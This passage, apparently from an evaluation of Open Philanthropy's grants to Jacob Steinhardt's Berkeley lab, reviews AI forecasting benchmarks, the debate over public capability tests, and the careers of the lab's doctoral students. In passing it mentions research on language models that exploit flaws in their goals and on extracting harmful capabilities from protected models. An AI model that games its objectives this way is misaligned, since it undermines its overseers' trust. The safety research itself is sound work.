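The lab also tried to automate forecasting. In 2022 it released Autocast, a set of questions for training models to predict events. Models did much worse than people on these questions. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described a system that did far better. It searches for news about a question, discards irrelevant articles, has language models reason about the rest, and combines several predictions into one.

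On questions from forecasting websites, the system's average Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined human forecasts. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The system achieved about 70% of the crowd's improvement over always answering 50%. That is impressive for 2024, but "approaching human-level" is a generous description of it. Testing on questions whose answers are already known also risks leaking those answers to the system. The researchers can restrict a search to articles from before the forecast date, but websites revise old pages, and a detail added later could reveal the answer.

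ForecastBench deals with this by asking about events that have not happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $100,000 to work with the lab on a benchmark, which is very probably this one. Some questions come from prediction sites, and a program generates the others from regularly updated data, such as share prices and records of armed conflict. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* describes the two human standards on ForecastBench's leaderboard, the median forecast of the general public and that of superforecasters. It also reports that models' forecasting scores improved steadily with the computing used to train them.

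In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described an AI forecaster that read 16 websites in two minutes and, after five minutes, gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The institute replied with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction sites, which more often require judgement about one-off events. Its method is similar to that of Halawi and colleagues' system. It searches, filters what it finds and combines the forecasts of several models. Combining forecasts is now common, and *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winning bot-makers in an autumn 2025 tournament did so.

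Finding the entries statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters doesn't show that they performed equally well. The tests for a difference gave p-values of 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry and 0.41 for Cassi AI's, which are too high to establish a gap but don't rule one out. The bigger weakness is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would have done on the later questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Parity is still the most likely reading of the results.

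### Whether public tests do harm

A test of what models can do also gives developers a target, which raises the objection that a lab concerned about powerful AI should not help companies build it. The objection applies more to MATH than to MMLU, because Hendrycks and colleagues said they wanted to help researchers raise scores on MATH. They released 7,500 of the problems for training, with worked solutions, and added more than five million other exercises to teach models the basics. Training on those exercises let a small model do about as well as one 130 times its size.

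At least one developer used MATH's training problems. The method that reached 69.6% on the benchmark in 2023 had GPT-4 write solutions to these problems, kept those with the right final answer and trained the model on them. This training was meant only to teach the model a format, but Steinhardt guessed that it accounted for about 8 points of the gain. He attributed most of the rest to GPT-4 being larger and better trained, which owed little to the lab. MMLU came with only a handful of practice questions per subject, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% on it without special training. Developers could still have used the MMLU score as a target, and Hendrycks and colleagues hoped the benchmark would be an enduring "goalpost".

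The usual reply is that society can't prepare for progress it doesn't see coming, and the contest provides some evidence for this. Without the tests, there would have been no 12.7% forecast to compare with the 50.3% result. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited that miss as a warning not to underestimate future progress. A reader of Steinhardt's post on the results said it had made them more worried about AI than anything else on the same forum that year. These are anecdotes, and it is hard to find a policy or safety decision that changed because of the contest. The warning was probably worth more than the help to companies, because large ones could easily have made their own practice problems, while few people were making dated public forecasts and checking them. The case for releasing the training data is weaker, since the forecasters needed only the test.

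A much broader accusation came up in the online discussion where Steinhardt revealed who had paid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had started the discussion with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), in which he argued that Open Philanthropy had let mistaken views control its funding. His main examples were a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that put the arrival of transformative AI about 30 years away and another by Joe Carlsmith that put the chance of disaster at around 5%. In a later comment, Yudkowsky added that funders who think the danger is remote, and pay for papers "just in case", tend to get papers that do more harm than good. He didn't name Steinhardt's lab or give examples of harmful papers in that comment.

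Most of the replies disputed the account of what people had believed. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, described a 2017 exercise in which eight Oxford researchers gave their median dates for human-level AI. The dates ran from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. Another commenter thought most of Open Philanthropy's safety money had gone to work aimed at nearer and more dangerous scenarios than Yudkowsky described, and a third called the "just in case" picture a poor model of how the staff thought. Owen Cotton-Barratt saw the reports as honest attempts to publish reasoning for others to criticise. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff were earnest but said they had underestimated how hard it is to keep beliefs about AI from drifting towards what pleases funders and friends.

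The replies were mainly about motives and dates, so they don't settle whether the papers did harm. One commenter cited the contest as evidence that nearly everyone, not just Open Philanthropy, had underestimated AI in the early 2020s. The commenter noted that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy had. Cotra's report had projected training runs costing $1 billion by 2025, while the superforecasters expected the largest in 2024 to cost $35 million. Yudkowsky replied that the superforecasters might have sensed what kind of disagreement the funder would welcome. The contest is also some evidence against the idea that the funder was paying for reassurance, since Open Philanthropy paid for forecasts that Steinhardt then publicly showed to be too slow.

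## Where the students went

If Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to enlarge the field, the students' careers are better evidence of whether the grants succeeded than their papers are. Seven doctoral students have a clear enough link to the lab to include here. Steinhardt has almost certainly supervised others since 2019, so the list is incomplete.

| Student | Time at Berkeley | Known co-adviser | Subject | Known jobs since |
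|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | There by 2020 | Not confirmed | Benchmarks, moral judgement | Center for AI Safety (2026) |
| Collin Burns | From about 2021 | Dan Klein | Honesty of language models | OpenAI, then Anthropic from December 2024 |
| Alexander Wei | There by 2021 | Not confirmed | Matching markets | OpenAI (2025) |
| Jean-Stanislas Denain | There by 2021 | Not confirmed | Forecasting | Epoch AI (2026) |
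| Meena Jagadeesan | From 2020 | Michael I. Jordan | Machine learning and economics | Not traced |
| Erik Jones | There by 2022 | None named | Robustness and misuse | Anthropic (2025) |
| Alexander Pan | Finished in 2026 | None named | Misalignment in AI agents | Not traced |

Two of the seven were last known to work at nonprofits, one in safety research at an AI company and one in capabilities at another. No current job is known for the other three (Burns, Jagadeesan and Pan). None of the seven is known to hold a university or government post. Sources from the second half of 2026 confirm only the jobs of Hendrycks and Denain, and the information on the other two known jobs is older.

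*Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a list of that year's Berkeley theses, names only Pan as Steinhardt's student. Co-authorship is a poor guide to who else belonged to the lab. ML Anthology's *Steinhardt, Jacob* lists 80 publications, many of them with other professors' students. Lisa Dunlap, for example, wrote a 2025 paper with Steinhardt and was about to join Anthropic as a research engineer, but BAIR (2026), the Berkeley AI lab's showcase of new graduates, lists Joseph Gonzalez and Trevor Darrell as Dunlap's advisers. Counting such collaborators would greatly overstate how many AI researchers came from the lab. So would counting postdocs such as Aditi Raghunathan, now at Carnegie Mellon, whose place in Steinhardt's lab is unconfirmed.

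### The four who designed the forecasting questions

Hendrycks, Burns, Wei and Denain designed the questions for the 2021 contest. Their later jobs have little in common.

Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU and MATH, is executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy and works to bring more people into the field. In 2026 it appointed a president and set up a Frontier Security Institute to work with national security agencies, according to the center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*. Hendrycks also writes for the public, as in the September 2026 newsletter *AISN #81* by Hiscott and Hendrycks. Counting jobs leaves out much of the effect of a career like this. For example, the center's *Compute Cluster* describes 80 A100 graphics processors that outside safety researchers can use for free, much the same service that Open Philanthropy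 bought for Berkeley through Hofvarpnir.

Burns was a second-year student of Steinhardt and Klein at about the time of the latent-knowledge paper, according to *Collin Burns on Alignment Research*, the introduction to an interview. The next major paper on Burns's website, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, comes from OpenAI. It is about drawing out a strong model's abilities with supervision from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Burns moved to Anthropic in December 2024, and the bibliography *Collin Burns* includes a 2025 paper on eliciting what language models can do without supervision. Burns therefore seems to have continued working at both companies on the question behind the Berkeley work, which was how to get good answers from a model without reliable human labels. In April 2026 the US government chose him to run its office for testing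 advanced AI, then dropped him within days.

Wei went furthest from the aims of the grants. At OpenAI, Wei ran the project whose model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to xquant's *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended up*. Wei told Scientific American that mathematics is a good testing ground because people can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. The team wanted methods that would also work outside mathematics. A colleague, Hsu, said everything in the project had to be useful for building artificial general intelligence and better products, so this was capability work by the team's own description. It is unclear whether Wei was still at OpenAI in late 2026.

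Denain's job is the closest to the work the four did together in 2021. Epoch AI's *Jean-Stanislas Denain* lists Denain as a senior researcher who leads the Insights team at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. Denain's articles from the summer of 2026 include one that tries to infer Chinese AI companies' strategies from 1,604 job advertisements and another that proposes a way to measure how much AI research has been automated. If the lab did turn Denain towards forecasting, the student grant's catch-all category, "other areas of machine learning", may have been more useful than it looked.

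### Jobs at AI companies

Three of the seven have worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether that is good for a funder worried about AI depends on what they did there, and on whether safety staff make these companies safer or just help them build AI faster.

Jones is the easiest student to call a success. The Future of Life Institute's *Erik Jones* describes a student of Steinhardt's who wanted to make future systems "more predictable, reliable, and aligned with human preferences". By April 2025 he was a researcher at Anthropic, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik JONES* (2025). *Erik Jones*, his page in the dblp bibliography, lists two papers from 2026, one on extracting harmful capabilities by training a model on the outputs of a better-protected one, and one on finding flaws in the character that developers give a language model. Both follow naturally from a 2025 paper he wrote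 with Steinhardt on how an adversary can combine several safe models to do something harmful.

Burns's work is harder to classify because a method that gets more out of a strong model could both help people supervise it and make it a better product. According to its *Research Projects*, the Center for AI Safety does not pursue research that makes a model safer by improving its general capabilities. That rule would clearly exclude Wei's olympiad project and might exclude *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, depending on whether one sees the extra performance as the goal or as a way to measure supervision.

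Some people think that even safety-minded researchers should leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks covered his resignation at length. It shows that someone who knew the company well and took the risk seriously decided against staying, though one resignation doesn't show that staying is a mistake.

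The opposite view is that people gain useful experience at companies and can take it elsewhere. Hendrycks appears to hold some version of this. The Center is a nonprofit that avoids capability-based research, but its new president, Devin Kim, came from xAI, where he led the development of tools for post-training, the later stage of a model's training. Hendrycks said that Kim would bring the "operational and technical leadership" the organisation needed. On this view, Wei's skills could still be useful for safety work, although nothing suggests that Wei plans to use them that way.

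Burns's few days in government show that having worked at a company can count against someone later, which neither view takes into account. The post was director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for evaluating advanced models. For anyone who wanted the lab to train people to reduce AI risks, it was probably the most valuable job that any of the seven came near. Officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Hansen in *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. The administration was then fighting the company in court over limits on military uses of its models. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also blames the Anthropic connection and reports that Burns held the job for four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan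 to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives a milder account, in which the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. None of the accounts suggests that Burns was unqualified.

### Transluce

Steinhardt has also moved partly outside the university. He co-founded and runs Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that launched in October 2024 to make open-source tools for analysing AI systems, according to the Singapore conference's profile of him. LawZero, another AI safety nonprofit, describes its product as a "public tech stack for understanding and debugging AI systems", meaning a set of tools anyone can use to find out why a model behaves as it does.

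The idea predates Transluce. In 2023, Schmidt Sciences gave Steinhardt a fellowship for a project to build AI systems that help people understand other AI systems. The lab's *LatentQA*, in which one model answers questions about another's activations, fits that description. So does a 2025 paper on "investigator agents" that draw out a language model's behaviours, which Steinhardt wrote with Percy Liang, his doctoral adviser, and others. It is fair to call Transluce a continuation of the lab's recent work on language models, but it has less to do with the aims of 2019. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, lists adversarial robustness, interpretability and forecasting among Steinhardt's interests, but not preference aggregation.

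None of the awards described earlier went to Transluce, and none of the four students whose jobs could be traced works there. Open Philanthropy made its May 2025 computing award to the university seven months after Transluce launched, so it evidently still thought the Berkeley group worth funding.

Steinhardt now has a staff to manage at Transluce, which very likely leaves less time for the lab's doctoral students, who depend heavily on their adviser. Any loss is difficult to see from outside. LawZero and MATS both describe Steinhardt as still active at Berkeley, and dblp lists 2025 papers with Stuart Russell and Alexei Efros, both Berkeley professors. But much of that research may have begun before Transluce existed, so a decline might not show up in the publications for another year or two. Nobody in BAIR's 2026 showcase names Steinhardt as an adviser, but that proves little, since the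 showcase also leaves out Pan, who finished a thesis that year.

### Did the grants train them?

Open Philanthropy paid for students in a safety-minded lab, and several of the lab's students became safety researchers. This is the simplest argument for the grants, but it is hard to tell how much the grants contributed, because these students were exceptional before they arrived, and they and the lab had chosen each other.

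Several of the students had strong records before they started at Berkeley and would probably have found good research jobs without Steinhardt. Jagadeesan's record is the best documented. By the time she reached Berkeley in 2020, she had come second in the basic research category of a national science competition, won a national award for undergraduate researchers and published a paper as sole author at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Wei had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. Jones had two degrees from Stanford. Burns had co-authored MMLU in 2020, about a year before starting the doctorate.

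Some students also arrived with subjects they had already worked on. Jagadeesan's publication list includes a 2018 paper on matching markets that she wrote with Wei while she was an undergraduate at Harvard, so the interest behind their 2021 paper with Steinhardt predates the grant.

It is also unclear whether the lab's grants paid for these students. Jagadeesan, like Hendrycks and Burns, had an individual fellowship from Open Philanthropy, which ran from 2021 to 2025. She also had a Berkeley fellowship from 2020 to 2023 and a Soros fellowship from 2020 to 2022, which she won while at Harvard. Together these covered every year from 2020 to 2025, so she may not have needed any of the 2019 student grant. Open Philanthropy could reasonably claim some credit for all three students, but through its individual fellowships rather than its grants to the lab.

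If a fellowship paid Jagadeesan's salary, Steinhardt could still use the student grant to take on someone else. This is probably the best case for the grants, because it doesn't depend on Steinhardt having improved students who were already brilliant. A professor can only accept as many students as there is money for, so an extra place in a safety-minded lab might add one person to the field. The number of extra places can't have been large. If a student costs $80,000 to $100,000 a year (an assumption, since Open Philanthropy gave no figure), $1,111,000 would pay for 11 to 14 years of study, or roughly four students for the length of the grant.

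Those students might have worked on safety anyway, since Berkeley had at least one obvious alternative in Stuart Russell's group. Niklas Lauffer, whom Russell co-advised on AI safety and reinforcement learning, was heading for Google DeepMind in 2026. But Steinhardt's lab seems to have affected what people studied. Most of Jagadeesan's papers are about markets and online platforms, but in 2024 she joined Pan, Jones and Steinhardt on a paper about language models that exploit flaws in their goals. She was a student of economics and computing, and might never have written about that in another lab. Her later career would show whether the interest lasted, but it is one of those that can't be traced.

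Other Berkeley graduates offer a rough comparison. BAIR's 2026 showcase lists 37 of them, of whom 20 named the company or university they were joining. Fifteen were going to companies, four to universities and one to both. None was going to a nonprofit, whereas two of the four Steinhardt students with traceable jobs work at one. This difference could arise because the lab steered people towards public-interest work or because such people applied to Steinhardt in the first place. The groups also differ in other ways. Many of the 2026 graduates work on robots, and Hendrycks and Denain may be traceable because nonprofits publish staff pages and newsletters. Four people are also far too few to show much. A better comparison would follow the applicants Steinhardt nearly accepted, but only Berkeley could identify them.
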